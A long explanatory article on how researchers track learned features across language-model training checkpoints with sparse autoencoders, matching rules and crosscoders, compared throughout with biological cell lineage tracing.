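# Tracking learned features across training checkpoints, and the comparison with cell lineage tracing

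## Learned features, training checkpoints and cell lineages

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time until the network does its task well. Researchers use feature tracking to try to describe what happens inside the network during training. They save copies of the weights at successive points (checkpoints), list the input properties that each copy represents (features), and decide which features on one list correspond to which on the next. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this method on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Some features responded to the same word throughout training, while others began as noise and gradually came to respond to a concept that many words share.

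Records of learned features at successive training checkpoints show features appearing, disappearing, splitting and merging, and they resemble the family trees that biologists draw for cells. Biologists have ways to find out which cell came from which. Whether researchers can do the same for features depends on what a feature is and how they measure it.

### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Each output position is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A layer with d neurons produces d numbers for each input, which form a vector, or point, in a d-dimensional "activation space". A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one vector per token. These vectors have about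 500 numbers in a small language model and about 5,000 in a mid-sized one.

The obvious way to read these vectors, one neuron at a time, works for some neurons in image-recognition networks, such as those that respond to curves and little else. It mostly fails in language models because such neurons are rare there and many respond to several unrelated things, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Neurons in the brain can also respond to more than one thing. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" of neuroscience also fired at pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

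Elhage and colleagues take the meaningful unit to be a direction in activation space. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, the input contains that feature to some degree aᵢ, and the activation vector is the weighted sum

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A feature may depend on the input in a complicated way, but the step from features to activations has to be linear.

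The word "feature" is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which seemed too broad, and any property a person can understand, which seemed too narrow because a network that predicts protein shapes might learn some chemistry that nobody yet understands. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. Ivanitskiy and colleagues add that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. The working definition complicates tracking features through training because it includes no test of whether two directions at two checkpoints are the same feature.

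### More features than neurons

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that kept its features perfectly separate could represent no more features than it has neurons. If the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that any one input contains only a few of them.

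Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to pass five features of unequal importance through two numbers. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

A colour example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows why sparsity matters for reading features back out. Red, green and blue are represented as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Dark red (one third red) then lands on the same point as salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. If at most two of the three colours may occur together, salmon is ruled out and every point has a single reading. They also proved that, for well-spread directions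 and random combinations, a simple readout recovers which features are active with high probability as long as their expected number stays within the order of d/log n, where n is the total number of features.

These results concern toy networks and idealised vectors, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The evidence that language models use superposition comes largely from what researchers find when they assume it and try to undo it.

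### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list. Finding the list is then a standard problem called sparse dictionary learning, and the usual tool for it in this field is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is itself a small network with one hidden layer, fitted to the activations of the large one. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, slightly simplified, it has two steps:

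z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation vector x and computes a code z, using a matrix E and offsets b and c; the function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code has one entry for each unit of the dictionary. These units are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are dimensions in x. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector as x̂. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions, just as the theory of features supposes. Fitting means adjusting E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible over millions of tokens:

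loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the entries in the code, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Without a further constraint, the fit could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by holding the length of each direction fixed.

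The L1 penalty has the side effect of pulling every activation toward zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. This rule fixes the number of active latents directly, and it gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity.

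To test whether the latents were meaningful, Cunningham and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 describe what activates each latent and then predict, from the description alone, how strongly the latent would respond to other text. Latents scored higher on this test than neurons or random directions did, though the advantage shrank toward the last layers. One latent responded almost exclusively to apostrophes. When the researchers removed its contribution from the network, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as expected. The same dictionary had two other apostrophe latents, one for endings like "'ll" and one for endings like "n't".

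A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and some latents estimate nothing. As a dictionary grows, a rising share of its latents stop responding to any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Two changes reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents fitted to GPT-4. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The dictionary was still far from complete. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

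Both defects affect tracking. If a latent is alive in one checkpoint's dictionary and its counterpart in the next is dead, the feature will seem to have disappeared, although the network may have kept it. The numbering of latents is also arbitrary, so it can't be used to match latents between two SAEs fitted from separate random starts. One way to avoid this matching problem is to use a crosscoder, which fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once.

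### Where checkpoints come from

Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume a training run that crashes, but they don't always publish them. When Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a suite of language models built for research on training, they counted the checkpoints available for every model in each earlier suite. GPT-2 and T5 had one each, OPT had two, BLOOM had eight and GPT-Neo had thirty.

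Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. One is the untrained network, ten come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the rest come every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order (half of them on a version with near-duplicates removed), and Biderman and colleagues supply tools that recover exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. The dense early spacing is useful because many researchers pay most attention to that period. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the output layer develops, used 32 checkpoints from each Pythia model, 20 of them from before step 10,000. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so they miss anything that appears and vanishes within such an interval.

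Later model families also have public checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all the intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training for models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, released checkpoints at intervals of 5,000 steps for a model with 3 billion weights, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its major intermediate checkpoints. *SwaFlow* (2026) provides 386 full training states for another kind of language model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which required models with fairly dense public checkpoints, uses Pythia, two generations of OLMo, and Crystal and Amber from the LLM360 project.

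Most of the leading open models are missing from that list because their developers publish only the final weights. A comparison by Qin and colleagues, for example, lists Llama 3 and Qwen 3 as not disclosing intermediate checkpoints. Checkpoints alone would also not be enough to connect a new feature with the text that produced it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 27 open-weight releases and found none that made its training data replicable or gave access to its training code. Outside researchers can therefore track features across training only in models whose developers released intermediate checkpoints, and these are mostly small by current standards.

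### How biologists trace cells

A cell lineage is the record of the cell divisions by which an animal develops from a fertilised egg. The most complete example is that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. *The Embryonic Cell Lineage of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Sulston, Schierenberg and colleagues, 1983) traced every cell from the fertilised egg to the newly hatched larva. An observer watched a living embryo through a microscope and sketched the nuclei by hand. In an interview, *Knight in Common Armor*, John Sulston explained a page of his notebook on which he had drawn one group of cells roughly every five minutes for about three hours, using coloured pens to show depth. A cell's name recorded its descent. In "MStpaaapa", each letter after "MSt" marks one division and shows whether the cell came from the front (anterior, "a") or rear (posterior,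 "p") daughter.

An observer could track only a few cells at a time, so the group assembled the tree from observations of many embryos. This method requires all embryos to develop alike, and with rare exceptions they did. The embryo generates 671 cells, of which 113 die on schedule in the hermaphrodite, the more common sex. The observers watched the dying cells become more refractile, shrink and vanish.

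In the worm's finished lineage tree, cells that look alike are not always closely related. Most of the worm's neurons come from the embryo's outer layer, but some come from the middle layer, and a few are sisters of muscle cells. A biologist who had inferred the tree from the appearance of the adult cells would have got those parts wrong.

Biologists cannot watch every cell division in a mouse or a tumour, so they tried labelling cells with dyes, isotopes and fluorescent proteins. In their review *The development of single-cell lineage tracing technology and its application in immunotherapy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that such labels fade as cells divide because daughter cells do not stably inherit them. *Retrospective Lineage Tracing*, a 2025 review, adds that fluorescent labels can separate only as many cell families as there are distinguishable colours.

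DNA barcodes solve both problems. Researchers insert a short, random stretch of DNA into the genome of each starting cell, for instance with a virus. A cell copies its genome, including the barcode, before it divides, so every descendant carries the same barcode, no matter how many divisions have passed or what kind of cell it has become. At the end of the experiment, the researchers sequence the cells and group them by barcode. A fixed barcode identifies the starting cell but not the order in which its descendants branched. To find that order, biologists use barcodes that change over time. The gene-editing tool CRISPR keeps adding small mutations to a target sequence, and cells that share more of these mutations separated more recently.

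Four terms from this work recur in the comparison with features:

- An **ancestor** of a cell is any earlier cell from which it came by one or more divisions.
- A **clone** is the set of all cells descended from one marked cell.
- **Fate bias** is the set of probabilities with which a cell's descendants become each of the possible mature types; in zebrafish, for example, barcodes have shown early cells that lean toward particular organs, as *Challenges and emerging directions in single-cell analysis* reports.
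- **Clonal expansion** is growth in the number of cells that belong to one clone, which biologists estimate from how often its barcode turns up.

Barcoding can give misleading results. The method assumes that each founder cell received a different barcode, as *barbieQ* (Fei, Maksimovic and Oshlack, 2026), a paper on software for counting barcodes, stresses. CRISPR editing also sometimes deletes marks that it made earlier. But these are errors in writing or reading a record that physically exists. Two cells share a barcode because a molecule was copied from one generation to the next, so their common ancestry can be inferred even when they look nothing alike.

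A network's features carry no such mark. Its weights pass from each training step to the next, but a feature is a pattern that researchers estimate afresh at each checkpoint. They link two estimates because the directions are close or because the same words activate both. Xu and colleagues started each SAE from the previous one, so every latent kept its number throughout, but that number labels an entry in the SAE's dictionary and isn't stored in the network. A barcode records descent, whereas feature tracking has to infer it from resemblance, the same kind of evidence that would have led researchers to misplace some of the worm's neurons. It is unclear whether even an unbroken chain of resemblances can establish that one feature came from another.

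## Linking dictionaries fitted separately at each checkpoint

When each checkpoint has its own SAE, researchers can link latents from one checkpoint to the next in two ways. One is to fit the SAEs independently and match their latents afterwards. This requires a measure of similarity and a rule for turning similarities into pairs, and both choices affect how many features seem to appear or disappear. The other is to start each SAE from the weights of the previous one, so that latent 500 at one checkpoint becomes latent 500 at the next. This makes matching unnecessary, but a latent could keep its number and come to represent a different feature.

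### Measuring how similar two latents are

Researchers can't match latents across independently fitted SAEs by number, because shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change the function it computes (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). They instead compare either the latents' directions or their responses to text.

Decoder cosine compares directions. For latents u and v with decoder directions d_u and d_v, it is

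cos(u, v) = (d_u · d_v) / (‖d_u‖ ‖d_v‖)

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Computing it requires only the two dictionaries, with no text. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, but each latent has tens of thousands of candidate partners, so the best match scores well above zero by chance. With 32,768 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one nearest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.18. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, allows for this by computing the same score for two random dictionaries of the same size.

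Activation correlation compares responses. Researchers run the same sample of tokens through the network at both checkpoints and record how strongly each latent activates on each token. If a_u(s) is the activation of latent u on token s, and ā_u is its average, the correlation is

r(u, v) = Σ (a_u(s) − ā_u)(a_v(s) − ā_v) / (‖a_u − ā_u‖ ‖a_v − ā_v‖)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the sample. It is 1 if the two latents rise and fall together exactly. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a 2024 project, linked latents in different layers of one network purely by such statistics. Its aim was a cheap estimate of how many features are new in a layer and how many come from earlier layers.

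The two measures can disagree. If training rotates a layer's whole activation space and the later layers adjust to compensate, every decoder cosine between the old and new latents will fall, but the correlations will not change because each latent still responds to the same tokens. Two latents can also respond to the same tokens but have different directions, and so affect the network's predictions differently. Correlation is less reliable for rare features, because a latent that activates on one token in 10,000 will be active only about twice in a sample of 20,000.

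*PhysSAE* reports both measures because directions and activations can behave differently. In language models, the difference seems to matter most early in training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched latents by correlation in *Features have life history. And we should care* and found that firing patterns settled long before decoder directions did. If they had matched the same latents by cosine, they would probably have recorded many more early deaths.

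### Turning similarities into matches

Once every old latent has a similarity score with every new one, the researcher needs a rule for choosing pairs and a threshold below which a pair does not count. A small invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Latents A and B come from the earlier checkpoint, X, Y and Z come from the later one, and the numbers are correlations:

| | X | Y | Z |
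|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Greedy matching pairs the two latents with the highest score in the table, removes them and repeats. It pairs A with X at 0.80. B's best remaining partner is Z, at 0.20, which is below the threshold. The researcher records B as dead because it has no match at the later checkpoint, and records Y and Z as births because they have no match at the earlier one.

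Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Pairing A with X and B with Z gives 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35, which is the highest total. Both of these pairs pass the threshold, so nothing dies and only Z is born. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one, which would be impossible with thousands of latents. A common version adds latents one at a time and rearranges earlier pairs whenever this raises the total. Here it would first pair A with X. When it adds B, moving A to Y lowers the total by 0.20, but pairing B with X instead of Z raises it by 0.55.

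Best-match assignment drops the one-to-one requirement and links each latent to its most similar counterpart. The result depends on the direction of the search. Searching from the old latents to the new ones links both A and B to X, while searching from the new latents to the old ones links both X and Y to A and leaves B unmatched.

| Rule | Matches | Deaths | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one-to-one | A–X | B | Y, Z |
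| Hungarian, one-to-one | A–Y, B–X | none | Z |
| Best match, looking forward | A–X, B–X | none | Y, Z |
| Best match, looking back | A–X, A–Y | B | Z |

The same six numbers therefore fit four different histories. B dies in two of them and survives in the others. If we match features forward in time, A and B seem to have merged into X. If we match them backward, A seems to have split into X and Y. A one-to-one rule can't record either event, so it records a split as one match and one birth.

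The effect of the threshold also depends on the matching rule. At a threshold of 0.7, greedy matching gives the same result as before, but Hungarian matching loses the pair A–Y, which scored only 0.60. A therefore dies, even though it had the highest similarity in the table. This happens because the algorithm maximises the total similarity before the researcher applies the threshold. If the researcher deleted all scores below 0.7 first, the algorithm would pair A with X, and B would die instead.

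One-to-one matching between dictionaries of equal size also forces the numbers of births and deaths to be equal. If each dictionary has n latents and m pairs pass the threshold, n − m old latents and n − m new ones are left unmatched, however the network changed. Researchers can avoid this by counting only latents that activate often enough to be considered alive, as Stecher and colleagues do. An unmatched latent then counts as a birth only if it is alive at the later checkpoint, and as a death only if it was alive at the earlier one.

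Paulo and Belrose compared Hungarian matching with best match on pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Both rules matched essentially the same share of latents, because the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. The rules can differ only when two latents have the same best match, which is what a real split or merge would produce. They could therefore differ little on average and still disagree often about splits and merges, the events that matter most for a family tree.

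Best match's one clear advantage over Hungarian matching is that it needs less computation. The running time of Hungarian matching grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 latents took 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, linking all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model for a single layer would take 51 days.

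### Choosing the threshold

Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on decoder directions and once on the corresponding encoder vectors. They accepted a pair only if both runs had chosen it and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. According to EleutherAI's account of the work, they chose that threshold because it excluded over 99% of the latents on which the two runs disagreed.

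A threshold is least arbitrary when it falls in a gap between two groups of scores, because moving it a little changes few decisions. The matched cosines had such a gap, with one peak at high values and another at low ones. Pairs in the high group tended to activate in similar contexts, while pairs in the low group were mostly unrelated. In one comparison, the average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder runs agreed and 0.33 where they didn't.

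But these SAEs all described the same finished network. Between two checkpoints the network changes, and if many features have changed partially, their scores may fill the gap between high and low scores. With a small shift in the threshold, many features counted as survivors would instead be counted as deaths and births. Thresholds also do not carry over from one measure to another. Stecher and colleagues required a correlation of 0.5, which cannot be read as a looser threshold than a cosine of 0.7 because correlation and cosine measure different things.

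Even when two SAEs are fitted to the same network, many latents in one have no counterpart in the other, so a latent at one checkpoint with no match at another is not by itself evidence that anything in the network appeared or disappeared.

A newer proposal, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), allows partial matches between latents. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible, to match latents by activation energy, which is roughly how much each latent contributes across the data. Each old latent's energy can be divided among several new latents, and each new latent can receive energy from several old ones, as long as the amounts add up to the right total for each latent. In the example above, A could pass part of its energy to X and part to Y. This represents splits and merges more naturally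 than a one-to-one rule, but anyone counting births and deaths still has to decide how small a share to ignore.

### An early attempt at matching

*Sparse Features Through Time*, Inglis's four-week project for a 2024 AI alignment course, was an early attempt to match SAEs across training. Inglis fitted SAEs to checkpoints of Pythia-70M and looked for latents that corresponded from one checkpoint to another. Inglis reported that the latents could be matched, and that simpler features appeared early in training and more complex ones later. That order agrees with the distributional simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that networks learn the simple statistics of their data before the complicated ones. Inglis hoped eventually to find out when a model acquires dangerous abilities such as deception.

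A successful match is better evidence than a failed one. Close similarity between latents in two independently fitted SAEs is hard to explain as an accident of fitting. A latent may have no match because the network lacked the feature at the other checkpoint, but there are other possible explanations. If the claim that complex features come later rests on matching alone, it depends on these failed matches.

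### Comparing populations of features

Researchers can avoid matching individual latents by sorting the latents at each checkpoint into types and comparing the proportions. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, did this for a bilingual English and Japanese model with 1.8 billion weights. They fitted a separate SAE with 32,768 latents to the middle layer at each of six checkpoints (steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240). For each latent, they collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. A latent counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of its texts were in that language, and otherwise as mixed.

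At the start of training, most latents responded to both languages, but to apparently random text. By the middle of training, more of them responded to only one. The share responding to both later rose again, but these latents now responded to the same idea in each language. One late latent, for example, activated where a text in either language was defining a term. The researchers also sorted the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand. Latents for a single word became more common up to the middle of training, and latents for a wider concept increased after that.

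The mixed category contained noise at the start and bilingual concepts at the end, so its size alone would have been misleading. A wider follow-up, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, dealt with this by adding a measure of meaning. It covers every layer of five models, from 150 million to 3.7 billion weights. For each latent, the researchers computed the entropy of the words that activate it, which is high when many different words do so. They then grouped words with similar meanings and computed the entropy again over the groups. Their score for how well a latent keeps to one meaning is

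monosemanticity = 1 − (entropy over meanings) / (entropy over words)

In their example, a latent activates on "dog" half the time, on "cat" 40% of the time and on "hat" 10% of the time. The entropy over words is 0.41. When "dog" and "cat" are grouped as one meaning, the entropy over meanings is 0.14, and the score is about 0.66.

In a middle layer of the largest model, mixed latents with low scores dominated until about 400 million tokens of training. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, the share of mixed latents fell sharply and scores rose. After that, the mixed share grew again while scores stayed high, as one would expect if the network first learned each language separately and then connected them. The late increase was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the smaller models.

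Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the bilingual latents mattered to the network. They ran the finished model, kept only the part of its middle-layer activations that 5,000 bilingual latents accounted for, and added a tenth of that to the same layer of the checkpoint at step 10,000. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 22.43 to 21.96. It fell to 22.17 with the same number of Japanese latents and to 22.28 with English ones. The gains are small, and they required running the finished model alongside the earlier checkpoint. Still, they give some support for comparing directions across checkpoints, at least from step 10,000 onward, because vectors from the end of training could hardly have helped a much earlier checkpoint unless some directions already meant roughly the same thing there.

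Researchers have also looked for features that emerge during training in a much larger model, Pythia-12B, using 25 checkpoints, ten of them at or before step 5,000. To look for features that emerge with model size, they compared the final versions of ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. To look for features that emerge with depth, they compared all 36 layers of Pythia-12B.

Comparing populations of latents avoids errors from wrong matches. It still depends on how well each SAE describes its checkpoint, and it does not show which earlier latents a later one developed from. A bilingual latent for "assign" might have developed from an English latent that came to include Japanese, from an English and a Japanese latent that merged, or from neither. All three histories would produce the same rise in the share of bilingual latents.

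### Starting each SAE from the previous one

Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, randomly initializes only the first SAE, which is fitted to the untrained network. At each later checkpoint, they continue fitting the previous SAE on the new activations. A latent's history is then the list of what the latent at that index responded to at each checkpoint, so linking latents requires no similarity score, threshold or assignment rule.

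They justify the approach by arguing that a network's activations change only slightly from one training step to the next. Let x_t be the activation vector for some token at step t. The argument makes two assumptions. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, never has a length greater than G. And the activations never respond too sharply to the weights: if the weights move by some distance, the activation vector moves by at most L times that distance. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by at most ηG, so

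‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ ≤ LηG

If the learning rate is smaller than ε/(LG), the activations therefore move by less than ε, however small a value of ε one chooses.

The mathematics is simple but doesn't establish everything the method relies on. The bound applies to a single step, and most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, over which the permitted change is up to 1,000 times as large. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient. Most importantly, the bound applies only to activations. Two very different dictionaries can describe similar activations almost equally well, so a small change in the activations can still change the best dictionary substantially. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect the previous SAE to be a useful starting point, but much less reason to expect latent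 500 to still represent the same feature when fitting ends. Xu and colleagues accept that real training may depart from these assumptions, and they offer continuity as a motivation for the method.

The method saves a lot of computation. In their example with Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and all later ones on 15 million each. They fitted an SAE to every checkpoint up to about step 22,000 and to every fifth one after that, because features change more slowly later on. The whole series took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE had used 300 million.

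Xu and colleagues compared the last SAE in the series with one fitted to the final checkpoint in the usual way. The two had similar reconstruction errors and numbers of active latents. This shows that the shortened fitting reconstructs well, but not that the directions had finished moving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that in a small transformer, the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the directions in separately started SAEs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. An SAE that has seen only 15 million tokens from a new checkpoint may therefore reconstruct it well even though some of its latents still have directions inherited from the previous SAE.

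### What the tracked latents did

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one word, such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to several related words. For example, a concept-level feature for user authentication activates on both "authentication" and the programming expression "getRole()". The main results come from an early layer of Pythia-410M, and Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other Pythia models and two reproductions of GPT-2.

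They describe three phases. During initialization and warmup, token-level features are already present and most other latents look like noise. An untrained network can have token-level features because each word enters it as its own random vector, so the activations for a given word can resemble one another before any learning. In the emergent phase, concept-level features begin to form and the noise decreases. In the convergent phase, both kinds of features settle into stable, interpretable states.

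The researchers then read the strongest examples for 256 randomly chosen latents and sorted the latents' histories into three patterns. In maintaining, a latent keeps to one word throughout. In grouping, it goes from noise to a word or a concept. In shifting, it moves from one word to a different word or to a broader concept.

A latent can also change in ways that don't fit neatly into any of these categories. One latent responded to the word "firm" throughout training. At the start, its examples included "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end, all of them were about companies, as in "prestigious law firm". The latent's index and the word it responded to stayed the same, but the meaning narrowed. It is the same feature if features are described by token, but it may not be if they are described by meaning.

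Because this sorting depends on reading examples, Xu and colleagues added a numerical measure of how far a feature has formed. They take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that activate a latent most strongly at the final checkpoint. Then they go back to each earlier checkpoint t and calculate

M(t) = average similarity among those 25 activation vectors − average similarity among random ones

M was usually high from the start for token-level features, while for concept-level features it began lower, rose and then levelled off. Most of the curves were smooth, so features seem to form gradually.

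This result depends less on tracking than it appears to. In its basic form, the measure uses the SAE only once, to select the 25 tokens at the end of training, and the measurements at earlier checkpoints come directly from the network's activations. A latent that changed its meaning halfway through training would therefore not affect them. But tokens that a latent groups together at the end of training are likely to be similar at that point, so selecting them then guarantees some of the rise in similarity. It also excludes any feature that existed only in the middle of training.

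Decoder directions also changed in three phases. The cosine similarity between each direction and its final direction was low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off near 1. Many directions kept moving after the latent's meaning had become stable. This gives SAE-Track an advantage over matching by cosine, which might lose a latent whose direction had drifted too far even though it still responded to the same words.

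Some of this late drift may come from the fitting rather than the network, because fitting continues at every checkpoint and an SAE's directions can keep moving long after its reconstruction error is flat. Running the same series of short fits on copies of a single checkpoint could measure how much drift occurs when the network doesn't change. Carrying the weights forward is unlikely to be the only cause of the drift, since directions also settled later than firing patterns in the SAEs that Stecher and colleagues fitted independently.

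### Whether a kept index means a kept feature

Starting each SAE from the previous one could make features look more continuous than they are. Even sharing a random seed seems to have an effect. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned that the developers of those SAEs had used the same seed for all of them, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on this. The SAEs in SAE-Track share far more than a seed, since each one starts with everything the previous one had learned.

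Xu and colleagues worried that early SAEs might use up the available latents on simple features and leave too few for the complex ones that come later. To check for this artefact, they ran the series backward, starting from the SAE for the final checkpoint and refitting it to earlier and earlier ones. Features formed in much the same way and their directions followed a similar pattern, so the overall trends don't depend on starting from the earliest checkpoint.

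The reversed series is weaker evidence about individual latents. It inherits weights at every step, as the forward series does, so any false continuity caused by inheritance would appear in both. Part of the agreement is also guaranteed, because a series that starts from the final SAE has a cosine of 1 with the final directions and can only move away from them. A stricter test would match latents between the forward and backward SAEs at the same mid-training checkpoint, then check whether the matched latents also have matching histories before and after that checkpoint.

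Inaba and colleagues criticised SAE-Track for lacking quantitative evaluation. The formation measure and the drift curves partly address this criticism, but they show only general trends. The classification into maintained, shifted and grouped latents, which is the part most like a lineage, still depends on human judgement.

Shifting causes the most difficulty. When latent 500 stops responding to one word and begins responding to another, SAE-Track records one latent that changed, while a matching method would probably record a death and a birth. The network may have turned one feature into another, or it may have kept the old feature while the SAE used that latent for something else. The index is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher could fit several SAEs from scratch to the later checkpoint and look for latents that respond to the original word. If such latents appeared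 repeatedly, the network had kept the feature and only the SAE had changed.

Xu and colleagues write that shifting "makes strict feature tracking across checkpoints impractical". They add that features that start out distinct may overlap or merge, that checkpoints are sometimes far apart, and that an SAE selects only some of the features it could have used. In one of the GPT-2 models, nearly all activations briefly pointed in almost the same direction early in training, and tracking became unstable around that point. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features change in general, and do not claim that it can follow every feature strictly from one checkpoint to the next.

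## Fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints

A crosscoder is a single dictionary fitted to all the checkpoints, so it needs no matching between checkpoints and no SAE carried over from the previous one. Each latent has a single set of activations but a different decoder direction at each checkpoint. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design to follow features through the layers of a network and to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to checkpoints from a training run.

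### One code and many decoders

Take one token in a fixed text and run the text through the network at each of T checkpoints. A given layer then produces T activation vectors for that token, x_1 to x_T. The crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix E_t for each checkpoint. It multiplies each vector by the encoder for its checkpoint, adds up the results and an offset c, and applies ReLU:

z = ReLU(E_1 x_1 + E_2 x_2 + … + E_T x_T + c)

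The result is the shared code. It has one entry z_i for each latent i, so the token has one activation for latent 500 and not one per checkpoint. A separate decoder matrix D_t, with its own offset b_t, then rebuilds the vector for each checkpoint from the same code:

x̂_t = D_t z + b_t

Each latent i has a decoder direction d_i(t) at each checkpoint t. A latent for the word "century" can therefore add quite different vectors to the reconstruction at steps 1,000 and 100,000, but it adds them on the same tokens.

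According to Lindsey and colleagues, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two places if it activates on the same data points, whereas an earlier method required it to have the same direction. The crosscoder is therefore closer to matching by activation correlation than by decoder cosine. It can also follow features through a rotation of the activation space, because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder.

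Training a crosscoder with F latents takes about as much computation as training a separate SAE with F latents for every layer or checkpoint it covers. In experiments on layers, Lindsey and colleagues found that crosscoders needed about twice the computation of separate SAEs to reach the same loss when compute budgets were large. But they expected that the latents of separate SAEs would be hard to group afterwards because of randomness in SAE fitting.

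### How the penalty produces a life history

In its original form, the crosscoder's loss is

loss = Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i z_i ‖d_i(t)‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints. The second multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction, called the decoder norm, and sums the products. An ordinary SAE usually fixes the decoder norms, but a crosscoder can let them differ between checkpoints, because halving a latent's activation and doubling its decoder norms leaves the products unchanged and so doesn't reduce the loss.

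Suppose a feature exists late in training but not early. The code is the same at every checkpoint, so whenever the latent activates, it also adds z_i d_i(t) to the early reconstruction. If the early activations have nothing in common on those tokens, any nonzero d_i(t) increases both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so the best early decoder norm is zero.

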